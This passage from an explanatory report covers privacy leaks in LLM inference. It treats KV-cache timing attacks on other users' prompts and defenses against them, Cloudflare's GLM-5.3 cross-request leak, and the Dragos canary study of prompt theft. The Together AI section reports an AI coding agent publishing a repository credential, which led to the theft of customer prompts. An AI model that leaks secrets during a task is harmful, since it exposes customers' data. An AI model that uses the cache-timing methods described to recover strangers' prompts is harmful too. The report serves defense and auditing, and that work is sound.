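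Addagada suggests adding the salt at the first private block and leaving the earlier blocks shared. The estimated TTFT is 41.2 milliseconds, which keeps 93 percent of the benefit of full sharing. If only 1,500 of the tokens are common, this falls to 63 percent. These figures are extrapolated from the A100 measurements, and vLLM can't yet apply a salt starting partway through a prompt. Chu and colleagues tested a similar rule on a real server, sharing a fixed system prompt of about 8,192 tokens and isolating everything else. On that workload, this rule was slightly faster than their own, more elaborate design.

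Addagada argues that isolating the common blocks would not deprive an attacker of any information, because everybody's prompts hit them. But Addagada also notes that system prompts often contain proprietary policies and tool definitions, which are what EarlyBird stole. Sun and Xiao add that even a hit on a published system prompt shows that somebody used the application recently, which could help an outsider monitor a person's activity or estimate a product's popularity. Sharing the cached system prompt only within the developer's own account avoids both problems and keeps most of the savings.

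### Sharing only some entries

SafeKV, designed by Chu and colleagues, treats every new cache entry as private at first and tries to share only entries without private text. Pattern rules detect items like email addresses and identity numbers, and a small language model checks text the rules don't flag. If the small model can't classify the text confidently, the main model classifies it using the earlier conversation. These checks run in the background, so they delay sharing but not the answer. In multi-turn chats, SafeKV reduced the time-to-first-token (TTFT) penalty of isolation from 50 to 12 percent on Qwen3-235B and from 118 to 34 percent on DeepSeek-R1.

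The protection depends on correct classification. The rules alone were right in fewer than 40 percent of cases. The small model was right on about 97 percent of ordinary test prompts but only around 50 percent of longer ones where context mattered. Chu and colleagues calculate the chance of a leak by multiplying the miss rates of the three stages. The result is too low if each rate comes from testing a stage on its own, because the main model receives only the doubtful cases and can't correct the small model's confident mistakes.

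CacheSolidarity rebuilt SafeKV, whose code is not public, and found that it missed the secrets in about 3 percent of prompts. One example was "I pick up insulin weekly", which reveals an illness without naming it.

As a backstop, SafeKV makes an entry private again if the ratio of different users to hits looks suspicious. The paper contradicts itself on whether a high or low ratio should trigger this. In one passage it is a high ratio, because many accounts are suddenly using an entry that only one had used. In another it is a low ratio, because a few accounts are hitting the same entry repeatedly. An attacker with many accounts would produce a high ratio and an attacker with one account a low one, so an implementation needs to detect both.

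CacheSolidarity, first released as PrefixWall, tracks who reuses cached text and does not analyze what the text means. Suppose three people fill in the same form with different names. The first person's prompt creates the cache entries. The second person's prompt matches them up to the name, and the system flags the last entry the two have in common. The third person can reuse everything up to the flag but nothing that the others stored after it, so correctly guessing the first person's name no longer produces a hit.

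The researchers acknowledge two gaps in CacheSolidarity. An attacker who is the first to reuse somebody's prompt and guesses the secret on the first try gets a full cache hit. If the secret is in the first block, there is no earlier entry to flag. In four collections of prompts, a language model guessed an average of 3.24 percent of the secrets on the first try, and between 0.01 and 1.35 percent of prompts had a secret in the first block. Overall, CacheSolidarity protected 96 percent of prompts. The 3.24 percent average is less reassuring if the attacker only wants to confirm a specific suspicion, because one guess is then enough.

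The delay was usually within 5 to 10 percent of the delay with full sharing, and the extra bookkeeping took 0.007 milliseconds per request. CacheSolidarity also saves time by switching its protection off when it estimates that server load will hide the difference between hits and misses. The administrator sets how much the response times of hits and misses must overlap before the protection switches off. In the researchers' test, no attack succeeded with this threshold above about 60 percent, but they recommend 20 to 40 percent for applications where speed matters most.

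### Delaying hits to look like misses

A provider could also let everyone share the cache but delay each cache hit until a miss would have been ready. The delay has to be long because response times for misses vary widely and an attacker needs only a statistical difference between hits and misses. Chu and colleagues argue that hits must wait almost as long as the slowest misses, which cancels most of the speed customers gain from caching. The GPU still skips the cached computation, so the provider can serve more requests.

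Delaying only the first token is not enough to hide a cache hit, because the engine keeps generating while that token waits, and the next few tokens then arrive in a burst. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) assumes an attacker who records when each token of the streamed answer arrives. On an unprotected Llama 3 8B server, the gaps between tokens alone separated hits from misses with an AUROC of 0.90, where guessing scores 0.5. Including the first token's delay raised the score to 0.99. Mirage therefore delays all the tokens by the same amount, which leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

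Mirage counts how many different continuations a user has tried after a sensitive opening, since reconstructing a prompt takes many guesses. By default, the first one gets a normal response and a second one soon afterwards triggers a delay. From then on, Mirage holds answers to prompts with that opening until at least the 97th percentile of recent cache-miss times. On Llama 3 8B, a user's first visit took 150 milliseconds and a request during an attack took 418. If Mirage had delayed every sensitive request, the first visit would have taken 417.

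On the largest model tested, with 14 billion parameters, Mirage reduced EarlyBird's success rate from 92.4 to 0.2 percent and InputSnatch's from 59.4 to 0.4 percent. The success rate of OptiLeak, a newer attack that uses the order of answers, fell from 68.8 percent to zero. When 64 users sent prompts with the same sensitive opening to a nearly full Llama 3 8B server, the time to first token was 611 milliseconds with Mirage, 542 with no defence and 1,858 with separate caches.

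Some signal remains after the delay. Yan and Zhang measured an AUROC of 0.53 on their smallest model and calculated from it that each guess reveals at most 0.06 bits. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the gaps between tokens still gave an AUROC of 0.63, which is 0.26 bits by the same formula.

Mirage's counter is also hard to set well. If each logged-in user has a separate allowance, an attacker with 100 accounts would apparently get 100 undelayed guesses. A single allowance for everybody prevents this, but in a stress test it delayed 93 percent of legitimate requests, from 25 to 87 milliseconds. The count also lapses over time, so with the default settings a locked opening can unlock after about 138 seconds of inactivity. Yan and Zhang advise providers to make this period longer than cache entries normally last. Some providers now keep entries for 24 hours.

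Sun and Xiao's design, Isonomy, also protects against the attacker's first guess, which gives the cleanest measurement. Each request belongs to a sharing group, which by default contains only that request. If a request hits a cache entry from outside its group, a controller holds the answer until it would have been ready without the hit. That time depends on which machine the request would have gone to, because routing favours the machine that already holds the prefix. Isonomy therefore works out where the request would have gone without the hit, then either predicts how long it would have taken there or reserves that computing time and lets other requests use it.

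With Isonomy on eight vLLM instances, an attacker's advantage over guessing was at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. An advantage of 0.07 means being right 53.5 percent of the time when hits and misses are equally common. Isonomy kept up to 98.4 percent of the throughput of full sharing, more than isolation by account did. The gain goes to the provider, because customers get neither a faster answer nor a discount when they hit someone else's entry. Isonomy counts such a hit as a miss in the usage figures and on the bill. Any design that delays hits has to do this, or the reported number of cached tokens would reveal the hit. Isonomy does not address small numerical differences in the output, such as those Gu and colleagues noticed in OpenAI's embeddings.

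Delaying the answer might not be enough, because a cache hit also frees the GPU sooner for the next request in the queue. Sun and Xiao tested whether customers of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini APIs could detect this. They sent either a very long prompt or a 64-token one, then timed another short request sent just afterwards. The first request's timing clearly revealed which prompt it carried, with an estimated advantage between 0.79 and 0.997. The second request's timing revealed nothing measurable, with an advantage of at most 0.037 at 95 percent confidence. On large services, it may therefore be enough to delay only the request that hits the cache. A company with one or two GPUs can't assume this, because attacks through other requests have worked in laboratories.

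### What providers document

The main commercial providers rely on isolating the cache, but their boundaries differ. In the table, the entries for OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic come from the companies' own documentation, and those for Amazon and Google come from CacheSolidarity. DeepSeek's level of sharing comes from its 2024 announcement, and its cache lifetime comes from Chu and colleagues.

| Provider | Who can share a cache | How long entries last |
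| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | One organization, within one processing region | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours on GPT-5.6 and later; at most 24 hours |
| Microsoft Azure | One subscription | Up to 24 hours |
| Anthropic's own API | One workspace | 5 minutes or 1 hour, restarting with each use |
| Amazon Bedrock | One account or organization | 5 minutes |
| Google Vertex AI | One project | 1 minute to 30 days |
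| DeepSeek | One user | Hours to days |

Anthropic used to isolate caches by organization and now uses a narrower boundary. Chu and colleagues list OpenAI and DeepSeek among the providers that isolate each user's cache, but OpenAI promises only to separate the caches of different organizations.

Cache lifetimes on Azure have been getting longer. Microsoft lets customers choose short, in-memory retention for GPT-5.4 and some older models. Newer models default to 24 hours and don't support the in-memory option.

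Companies that run their own servers can't rely on these boundaries. According to Sun and Xiao, vLLM and SGLang let a client restrict cache reuse to as little as a single request, but the client has to ask for it.

### What an outside auditor can check

An auditor with two ordinary accounts can test the basic protection in most of these designs, but needs access to code or configuration to find out whether it applies everywhere and how it behaves on real prompts.

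| Design | What queries can show | What needs code or configuration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caching off | Repeating a prompt brings no cached tokens and no visible speed-up | The setting on every machine |
| Separate caches or salts | An account hits its own new prompt, but a second account does not | How the software derives the salt, who can choose it, and whether every route applies it |
| SafeKV | Whether invented personal details become shareable | Error rates on real prompts, and the rule for making entries private again |
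| CacheSolidarity | Whether one account's wrong guess blocks another's later correct guess | The load threshold, and when protection was off |
| Mirage | Whether a second guess triggers the delay, and whether hits and misses then look alike | Which openings count as sensitive, how allowances work, and how fast the counter forgets |
| Isonomy | Whether a first guess takes equally long when right and when wrong | The sharing groups, and how the controller estimates the time of a miss |

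The Stanford audit's random-letter prompts could mislead an auditor testing these designs. SafeKV might classify random letters as harmless and share them, so the test would detect global sharing even if the system protected every medical record. An auditor would need realistic but invented personal data. CacheSolidarity would probably fail the Stanford test too, because each measurement is a single correct guess about a new prompt, which CacheSolidarity doesn't block. That result would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the design blocks later guesses.

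OpenAI's `cached_tokens` field counts the tokens that OpenAI bills as cached, but the company warns that eligibility for the lower price doesn't guarantee that the machine reused anything. The count can therefore differ from what is physically cached, so an auditor who sees a zero should also measure the timing.

Isonomy is designed to look like separate caches from outside, so even both measurements together couldn't tell the two apart if Isonomy is built well. If a contract promises that a customer's cache entries will never serve anyone else, only someone who can inspect the running system can confirm that the promise is kept.

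## The Cloudflare cache memory leak

Separate caches, salts and delays control which stored results a request may reuse. They can't help when a fault makes the engine read leftover memory without looking up a stored result. This happened at Cloudflare between August 27 and September 9, 2026, on Workers AI, its service for running models. Customers who sent very long prompts to GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, received answers containing text from other customers' requests.

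Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026), published on October 26, attributes the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, the serving engine. Cloudflare counted 155 affected responses, or about 12 a day. The count doesn't show how many customers had their data exposed, because one response could contain text from several people's requests.

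### A prompt that did not fit

Cloudflare runs prefill and decode on separate GPUs because prefill is usually limited by computing speed and decode by memory, according to *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*. The prefill machine computes the prompt's keys and values, then copies them to the decode machine by remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one computer write directly into another's memory.

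The first fault was in the configuration. GLM-5.3 accepted up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the KV cache on the prefill machines had room for only 681,280. *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Cloudflare knew about the gap before launch but assumed that SGLang would return an error for any prompt that didn't fit.

SGLang marked such prompts as rejected but also replaced them with a one-token placeholder. According to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), a later check tested whether the request had finished, not whether SGLang had rejected it, so the request went on to the decoding machine. That machine had already reserved enough memory for the full prompt. The prefill machine filled only one page of that memory, but the decoding machine read every page.

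For example, suppose a page holds four tokens, and customer A's 20-token prompt has just occupied pages 1 to 5 on the decoding machine. Customer B then sends a 20-token prompt, but the prefill machine has room for only 12 tokens. SGLang swaps B's prompt for the placeholder, and the prefill machine writes page 1. Pages 2 to 5 still hold the keys and values of A's last 16 tokens. The model therefore answers a prompt made up almost entirely of A's text, and B receives the answer.

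The cache stored keys and values instead of readable text, but this did not protect A's data, because the model uses prompts in that form and the attention calculation does not record which customer they came from. The model turned A's data back into readable language, and B got a fluent answer with HTTP status 200, the code for success.

### Why the old data was still in memory

When a request ends, the engine marks its pages as free but leaves their contents in place until another request overwrites them. Cornelißen notes that inference engines commonly do this for speed. Erasing a page takes an extra write, which is normally unnecessary because the next request fills the page before reading it. Skipping the erase is safe as long as no request reads a page that it hasn't filled.

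If Cloudflare had erased the pages, its customers would not have received other people's text, though their answers would still have been useless. It would take less computation to compare the number of pages that arrived with the number reserved, and to stop the request if they differ. Turning off prompt caching would not have helped, because every request needs a KV cache while it runs.

Reused disks can leak data in a similar way. In September 2026, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed a flaw in Containers, its service for running customers' programs, that could expose data left on disk by earlier workloads. Researchers at the company Accomplish had found the flaw.

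### Data that arrives after the page has a new owner

While examining the incident, the SGLang team described a related group of bugs that it calls "distributed use-after-free". In an ordinary use-after-free bug, a program frees memory but keeps using it, even though another part of the program may now own it. In the distributed version, the program that keeps using the memory is on a different machine.

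Suppose customer A cancels a request while the prefill machine is still sending its keys and values. The decoding machine frees A's pages and assigns them to customer B. The prefill machine is still writing to those pages through RDMA, which doesn't involve the decoding machine's processor, so the rest of A's data lands in B's cache. B's answer may then draw on A's prompt.

This can happen with prompts of any length, so a larger cache doesn't prevent it. Erasing pages when they become free doesn't prevent it either, because the stray data arrives afterwards. The decoding machine has to confirm that the transfer has stopped before it reuses the pages.

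According to Cornelißen, these faults affect default configurations going back to SGLang's 0.4 series in early 2025. They occur only when prefill and decode run on separate servers and Mooncake, NIXL or MORI moves the cache between them. The 155 responses at Cloudflare came from the placeholder bug, so they are not evidence of how often late writes have leaked data.

### Warnings before and after launch

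Cloudflare's tests before launch could not have revealed the leak because, according to both Digital Matters and Cornelißen, nobody checked the content of the answers. Digital Matters reports that the tests covered status codes and streaming output, while Cornelißen mentions status codes and speed. A fluent reply made from a stranger's prompt passes all these tests, and may arrive quickly because the prefill machine has processed only one token.

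Another SGLang user had reported on July 6, 52 days before GLM-5.3 launched on Workers AI, that aborted prefill requests made the decoding machine generate garbage. The user described this as a malfunction, not a privacy problem. The privacy risk is easy to miss on a private test server, where any leftover text comes from the tester's own earlier prompts. On a shared server, the garbage may be somebody else's data, so engineers should trace its source before classifying it as a quality problem.

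Gadi Evron, a researcher at the security company Knostic, reported the leak late on September 8 through Cloudflare's bug bounty program. Cloudflare declared an incident the next day and reproduced the leak within 25 minutes. It took the model offline for customers at 14:00 UTC and restored it at 19:40 with a corrected configuration and a patched engine.

The status page that day listed "increased errors" and did not mention exposed data. Cloudflare published the full explanation 47 days later. It had a good reason to delay the technical details, because other companies were running the same engine and SGLang did not release version 0.5.22, the minimum Cloudflare recommends, until October 19. But Cloudflare could have warned affected customers privately without describing the bug. Digital Matters and Cornelißen both observe that Cloudflare did not say in its post whether it had done so.

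### Checking answers at the capacity limit

Cloudflare could have caught the fault with a question whose answer it already knew. The test needs two or more accounts:

1. Fill the server's memory with long, invented prompts from several accounts. Put a different canary, meaning a unique fake secret, in each one.
2. From another account, send a long prompt with a random code word near the beginning and a request at the end to repeat it.
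3. Do this with prompts just below the cache's capacity, just above it, and close to the full context window.
4. Accept only the correct code word or a clear error. Search every other answer for the canaries.

Above 681,280 tokens, SGLang discarded the whole prompt, including the code word. The chance of guessing eight random letters is about one in 209 billion, so a single request should have been enough to reveal a problem. But a working model sometimes overlooks a detail in a very long prompt, so the tester should repeat any failure and compare it with results just below the limit.

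The code word is better than the canaries at detecting the fault, because the model might not repeat a canary even when it is reading the wrong pages. But a canary in the answer is much stronger evidence of a leak, since it shows that the model read another account's data and did not just lose part of the prompt.

An outsider could run a similar test without knowing the cache's capacity. Cloudflare charges $1.40 per million input tokens for GLM-5.3. Ten prompts, rising in equal steps from 100,000 to one million tokens, would total 5.5 million tokens and cost $7.70, plus a little for the answers. Four of them would have exceeded the capacity. If a live service fails the test, the tester may receive a stranger's data, so an auditor should stop at the first suspicious answer and report it. The provider can avoid this risk by testing on a separate copy of the system that holds only invented prompts.

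An auditor with access to the server's startup log can even more simply check that the cache size SGLang records there is at least as large as the permitted context. This check needs repeating whenever the model or its configuration changes. *Cloudflare increases LLM concurrency through precision reduction without quality loss* (Bhayani, 2026) reports that, for another model, Kimi K2.6, Cloudflare's machines could hold about 686,000 tokens with 16 bits per number in the cache and 1.37 million with 8 bits. If an administrator went back to 16 bits and left a one-million-token context window unchanged, long prompts would no longer fit.

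Neither test is likely to find late writes. To look for them, a tester would have to cancel many requests partway through the transfer while other accounts are using the server, then check the other accounts' answers for canaries from the cancelled prompts. Because the fault depends on timing, a few clean runs would prove very little.

### Repairs at Cloudflare and in SGLang

Cloudflare tripled the capacity of the prefill cache to about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the context window. It patched SGLang to reject overly long prompts before any data moves between machines, and it now compares cache size with context length before deploying a model. Any one of these changes would have prevented the placeholder leak, so a mistake in one no longer exposes customers by itself.

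Limiting the context window would have worked too. In June, Cloudflare's *Introducing GLM-5.2 on Workers AI* (2026) had announced the previous version of the model with a limit of 262,144 tokens, a quarter of what the model supported. With that limit, no permitted GLM-5.3 prompt would have overflowed the cache.

Companies that run SGLang themselves have to install the fixes. Version 0.5.21 protects servers that use Mooncake or NIXL by default, while those with MORI need 0.5.22. The SGLang team postponed some corrections to 0.5.23 and did not add the fixes to older release lines. It published temporary settings for companies that can't yet upgrade from 0.5.19 or 0.5.20, but these don't replace the update.

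SGLang also has an optional checksum for detecting corrupted transfers. A checksum is a short number calculated from a larger amount of data. The decoding machine compares the checksum of the cache it received with that of the cache the prefill machine sent. If they differ, the data changed on the way. The option is off by default because it takes extra computation, and it doesn't yet support every model architecture.

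A checksum would catch a fault like Cloudflare's if the decoding machine computed it over all the pages it was about to read, because the leftover data would cause a mismatch. If the decoding machine included only the one page that the prefill machine had sent, the two checksums would match and the leak would go unnoticed. An auditor therefore needs to know which pages the checksum covers, as well as whether the option is on.

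SGLang has since become stricter about settings it can't apply. Earlier versions adjusted or ignored some unsupported settings and continued with a warning. *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (December 4, 2026), from LMSYS, the organization behind the engine, states that "a silent override is a bug". In the cases version 1.0 addresses, the server refuses to start or returns an error to the client. The announcement's example is a setting for faster text generation, so administrators should still compare cache size and context length themselves.

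### A leak without an attacker

Cloudflare's customers received other people's text without looking for it, whereas a timing attack needs somebody to make guesses. Cloudflare found no evidence of deliberate exploitation, and the affected requests resembled ordinary use with long contexts.

But anyone who discovered the fault could have exploited it easily. One prompt just over the limit cost about 95 cents at the standard price and might have returned a stranger's text, although the attacker couldn't choose whose. The Stanford audit's method would not have found the problem, because its prompts were far below the limit and it did not check what the answers contained.

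The ChatGPT leak that Moia and colleagues mention was an earlier case of this kind, on March 20, 2023. It came from the software around the model, not from the model's memory. OpenAI kept copies of user information in Redis, a fast in-memory database, and its servers reused the same connections to Redis for many users. According to OpenAI, a bug in the open-source client library redis-py could leave a reply waiting on a connection if the server cancelled a request at the wrong moment. The next request on that connection, from a different user, then received the old reply. Usually this caused an error, but if the reply had the expected data type, the application accepted it. A change OpenAI made that day greatly increased the number of cancellations. Some users saw the titles of other people's conversations, and the bug may have exposed payment details, including the last four digits of card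 numbers, for 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI later added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it.

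## The Dragos study of planted secrets

Cloudflare's customers could see that something was wrong because other people's text appeared in their answers, but when somebody copies prompts inside a provider, the customer gets a normal answer and notices nothing. In 2026 the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos used planted secrets, called canaries, to detect such copying from outside. HD Moore, its chief research officer, led a team that sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. Each prompt contained its own canaries, and the team watched for anybody using them.

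Moore (2026) reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* on November 19 that the canaries had exposed breaches at three providers, theft of prompts, and failures to honor zero data retention (ZDR) settings. Dragos did not name the companies.

### One secret in one prompt

The canaries in *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) were AWS keys, passwords, server names and web links that existed nowhere else. AWS is Amazon's cloud service, and a key lets its holder log in to an account. The AWS keys worked, but the accounts were empty, so a thief who tried a key would leave a record of the attempt and find nothing to steal.

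Suppose an auditor sends key 1 to provider A, key 2 to provider B, and key 3 to provider B through a gateway, and records which key went where. If a stranger later logs in with key 2, the key must have leaked from the prompt sent directly to B. If strangers use only key 3, the leak could be at the gateway, at B, or at a company between them that the auditor doesn't know about. Sending many more keys by both routes would help distinguish these possibilities.

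The auditor's own computers could also leak the list. The auditor can check for this by generating some extra keys and never sending them to anyone. If a stranger uses one of those keys, the leak is on the auditor's side.

Other researchers have used canaries in similar ways. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced which programs collect web pages for which chatbots. Coin Insider describes a study of 28 paid and 400 free gateways in which 17 touched the researchers' planted AWS credentials. Dragos extended the method to the companies that operate behind the gateways, often out of customers' sight.

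### Intruders inside three providers

Attackers had broken into at least three inference providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the providers processed them alongside the planted ones.

The largest breach involved a couple of hundred AWS keys, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Dragos had sent each key in exactly one request to one provider, during a few short periods in late October. The attacker took every request Dragos sent in those periods, including some the provider had rejected before any model ran, which means the attacker was copying traffic where it first entered the provider's systems.

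The attacker tried some of the keys within hours. They listed stored files, searched the services where companies keep passwords, and tried to create new user accounts that would let them back in later. The planted keys led to tens of thousands of calls to AWS. On November 1 the same attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing break-ins, but only to check whether keys they already had still worked.

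A single rented server used secrets from two of the providers, so one attacker appears to have been inside both at once. The unique secrets made this connection visible, whereas each provider on its own would have seen only its own stolen data.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the requests stolen in the other two breaches included some marked ZDR. A provider that stores nothing still has to read a prompt to answer it, and an intruder can copy the prompt at that moment.

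### Marketplace sellers who kept the prompts

Some leaks happened without a break-in. One online marketplace for AI computing gives each request to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers there offered models cheaply, turned on request logging and read what customers sent. Dragos did not name the marketplace or connect it with OpenRouter.

The sellers looked like individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and made login attempts by hand, then tested several of the planted AWS keys from the same machine. This is strong evidence that a person had read the prompts, since an automated link checker would not normally try to log in to a server.

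Dragos had sent one of the keys through a different gateway, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The gateway has since told Dragos that it stopped. Dragos also traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it could not identify, and one seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

A customer might choose a gateway, read its privacy policy and check the provider it lists, and still not know about the seller who answers the request. According to Cornelißen's summary, Moore advises avoiding such marketplaces, partly because some of the cheap capacity runs on stolen keys.

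### Prompts that reached other companies

Between July and October, a Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the planted prompts sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for prompts that Dragos had marked ZDR or "no data collection", so the marking apparently gave little protection. The lab's systems also opened links from prompts that Dragos had sent to US companies reselling its models, so choosing a US host did not keep those prompts from the lab.

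A program on another cloud service later tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only when the prompts had been sent to this lab's models. The Hacker News also describes a large US provider that was still opening a link more than two months after a single request to its search service. Opening a link during a search is normal, but doing so two months later shows that somebody had kept it.

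In one case, somebody posted a secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt containing it. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had disclosed only its first eight characters, so whoever posted it had access to a copy of the prompt that had been stored for more than three weeks. The people in the chat may have been investigating Dragos's complaint.

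### OpenRouter's response

On November 22, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's version of one model. It had also notified all potentially affected customers. The findings did not show a breach of OpenRouter itself.

The figure of 125 includes endpoints from providers that Dragos had flagged and others that OpenRouter removed as a precaution, so it is not a count of leaks. Providers must now pass a check before OpenRouter restores an endpoint's status. OpenRouter is also adapting the canary method to run tests continuously, and is checking network routes for providers that forward requests to other companies.

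This was a much firmer response than OpenRouter gave to Fahey's report of cache sharing, but as of December 1 it had not named the providers it removed. Cornelißen points out that neither company has said whether the removed providers are the three that Dragos found breached.

### What the providers disclosed

Together AI's *Security event* (2026) told customers that some prompts from June and July had leaked. The company had collected samples of real requests for software testing and stored them in a private repository on Hugging Face. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an AI coding agent then included a credential for that repository in code it published on GitHub. An automated scan found the credential and Together AI withdrew the code, but an intruder had already obtained the credential and used it to download the samples.

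The intruder searched the samples for credentials to other services and tested the ones they found. Five of the tested credentials were Dragos canaries, which confirms that the leak exposed some of the study's prompts. Together AI is still reviewing whether the samples also contained real credentials. It has since made ZDR the default for new accounts and now checks all proposed code changes for credentials.

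Phala, another provider, reported that an attacker had taken over an inference server running without its full security protections. The attacker could read requests as the server processed them. This exposed requests to one DeepSeek model sent through OpenRouter between October 21 and November 8.

A third company, NEAR AI, disclosed in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder had used a flaw in the serving engine SGLang to run code on one of its servers. On November 8, the intruder could have watched requests on that server, including those in NEAR AI's "confidential mode". Phala's exposure ended the same day, but that is not evidence that the two attacks were connected or that Dragos detected the one at NEAR AI.

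Because of a routing error, Novita sent more requests for models from the Chinese company MiniMax to MiniMax's own API than customers had been led to expect. Novita warned that others might have read or stored the contents. MiniMax then said in a notice on November 24 that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, logged them and automatically opened some of them, including links from requests marked ZDR. MiniMax says it has deleted the stored links and switched off this process on the routes it has confirmed. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties.

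| Company | What matches the Dragos study | What is not confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Together AI | The intruder tested five Dragos canaries | Whether it is one of the three breached providers that Dragos counted |
| Phala | The exposure includes late October, when the largest theft took place | Whether the same attacker was responsible |
| Novita | It forwarded requests to the company that made the model | Whether it is one of the US resellers whose prompts reached the Chinese lab |
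| MiniMax | It is a Chinese lab whose systems opened links in prompts marked ZDR | Whether it is the lab in the study |

The dates also suggest that Together AI was breached first. Dragos puts the start of that breach in mid-July, and the last of the main dates for Together AI's samples is July 14. However, the notice gives the dates of the requests, and the intruder may have downloaded them at a different time.

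If MiniMax is the lab in the study, its explanation would account for a system that opened many links soon after receiving them. It wouldn't by itself explain the attempts to copy private repositories or the link in the Feishu chat.

### Why tests of the model miss these leaks

Tests of a model compare prompts with answers, so they can't detect someone copying a prompt, which changes neither. At the provider with the largest breach, an auditor could not have learned anything about the thief by questioning the model, no matter how many questions they asked. Some of the stolen requests never reached the model, so there was no answer to examine.

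Timing tests have the same limitation. Even a perfect cache test would provide no information about Together AI's samples, which were in a repository on another company's servers.

Dragos needed no special access beyond the ability to send prompts. The key was to look for evidence in its own AWS accounts, web links and servers, where a thief would leave traces after reading the prompt.

The seller who added hidden tokens is a partial exception, because changing a prompt can affect the answer or the token count. An auditor might detect the change from outside, but that wouldn't show that the seller had kept a copy of the prompt.

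### How many planted prompts are enough

Suppose the chance that somebody reads a given prompt and then uses its secret is *q*. If the prompts are independent, the chance of detecting at least one use among *n* prompts is

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If somebody reads and uses one prompt in 1,000, then *q* is 0.001. With 1,000 planted prompts, the chance of detection is 63 percent, and with 3,000 it is 95 percent. In general, a 95 percent chance of detection requires about 3/*q* prompts. At Cloudflare's price for GLM-5.3, 3,000 prompts of 500 tokens would cost $2.10, plus a little for the answers.

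Dragos had to divide its two million prompts among many services. If it had spread them evenly over the roughly 2,000 routes it traced, each route would have received about 1,000. A leak affecting one prompt in 1,000 would have had a better than one in three chance of going undetected on any given route.

The rate *q* is how often somebody reads a prompt multiplied by how often a reader uses the secret in it. If a thief copies one prompt in 100 and tries one in ten of the secrets, *q* is 0.001. If the thief still copies one prompt in 100 but tries only one secret in 100, *q* falls to 0.0001 and the auditor needs about 30,000 prompts. If 3,000 secrets remain unused, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one prompt in 1,000 is both read and acted on, but the share that is read could be far higher.

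The formula also assumes that thefts are spread evenly over time. They may not be, so spreading prompts over time is better than sending more of them at once. Suppose an intruder copies everything for one hour in a 30-day month. An auditor who sends 3,000 prompts in a ten-minute burst at a random time has roughly a one in 600 chance of overlapping with that hour. Sending one prompt every 15 minutes takes only 2,880 prompts over the month, and about four of them will be stolen. If intruders try half of the keys they steal, the auditor has a 94 percent chance of seeing at least one of those four used.

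The auditor also has to keep watching after the last prompt. Nobody opened the link in the Feishu chat until the 24th day, so a one-week test would have missed it.

### What a used or unused secret proves

An unused secret is weak evidence that nobody read the prompt. Somebody who collects prompts to train a model, or to learn about a competitor, has no reason to try an AWS key. A careful thief might also avoid a key that looks like a trap. Planting several kinds of secret helps, because a person who ignores a password may still open a link, but it can't detect somebody who only reads the prompts.

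An opened link is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that a person read the prompt. Security software often opens links automatically to check for malicious pages, and a model with a search tool may open one to answer the question. To help rule out the model, an auditor can use endpoints without web access and give the model a task unrelated to the link. If something still opens the link, software outside the model has probably processed the prompt.

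Whether this breaks a ZDR promise depends on timing and on what the company kept. A scanner that opens a link immediately may do so without storing it. MiniMax did store links in its logs, and the US provider that returned after two months must have kept some record. Using a stolen key is the clearest sign of harm, since no ordinary safety check requires logging in to a customer's AWS account.

Dragos named no providers, so outsiders can't check its list of which secret went where. Customers can't tell from the study whether they were affected and have to rely on notices from OpenRouter or the providers. This makes Together AI's disclosure valuable, because in it a provider confirmed that Dragos's secrets were in stolen data.

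### Testing a ZDR setting

OpenRouter lets developers restrict requests to zero data retention (ZDR) endpoints by setting `provider.zdr` to true. They can also change `provider.data_collection` from its default of `allow` to `deny`, which excludes providers that may store data. Refusing to let providers train on prompts is a weaker protection, because it doesn't exclude providers that keep prompts for other reasons.

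Dragos recommends checking that these settings change where requests go. A developer could send two equal sets of canary prompts over the same weeks, one with ZDR on and one with it off. If strangers open links only from the unprotected set, the setting is at least keeping requests away from whoever opens the links. If they open links from both sets at similar rates, as the Chinese lab's systems apparently did, the developer knows not to rely on the setting.

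Sending prompts directly to the company that runs the model means fewer parties can read them, and Dragos considers this the smallest exposure available with a cloud service. It doesn't protect against a breach at that company, but leaving real passwords and keys out of prompts limits the damage. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, has told customers to treat any secrets they sent to three of those models as exposed.

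## Audits of trackers in chatbot websites and apps

Dragos's planted secrets exposed people who copied prompts after the prompts had left the user's computer. A conversation can also leak earlier, from the browser or phone. Most chatbot websites load trackers, scripts that report visitors' activity to outside companies for analytics or advertising. These scripts can read the conversation on the page.

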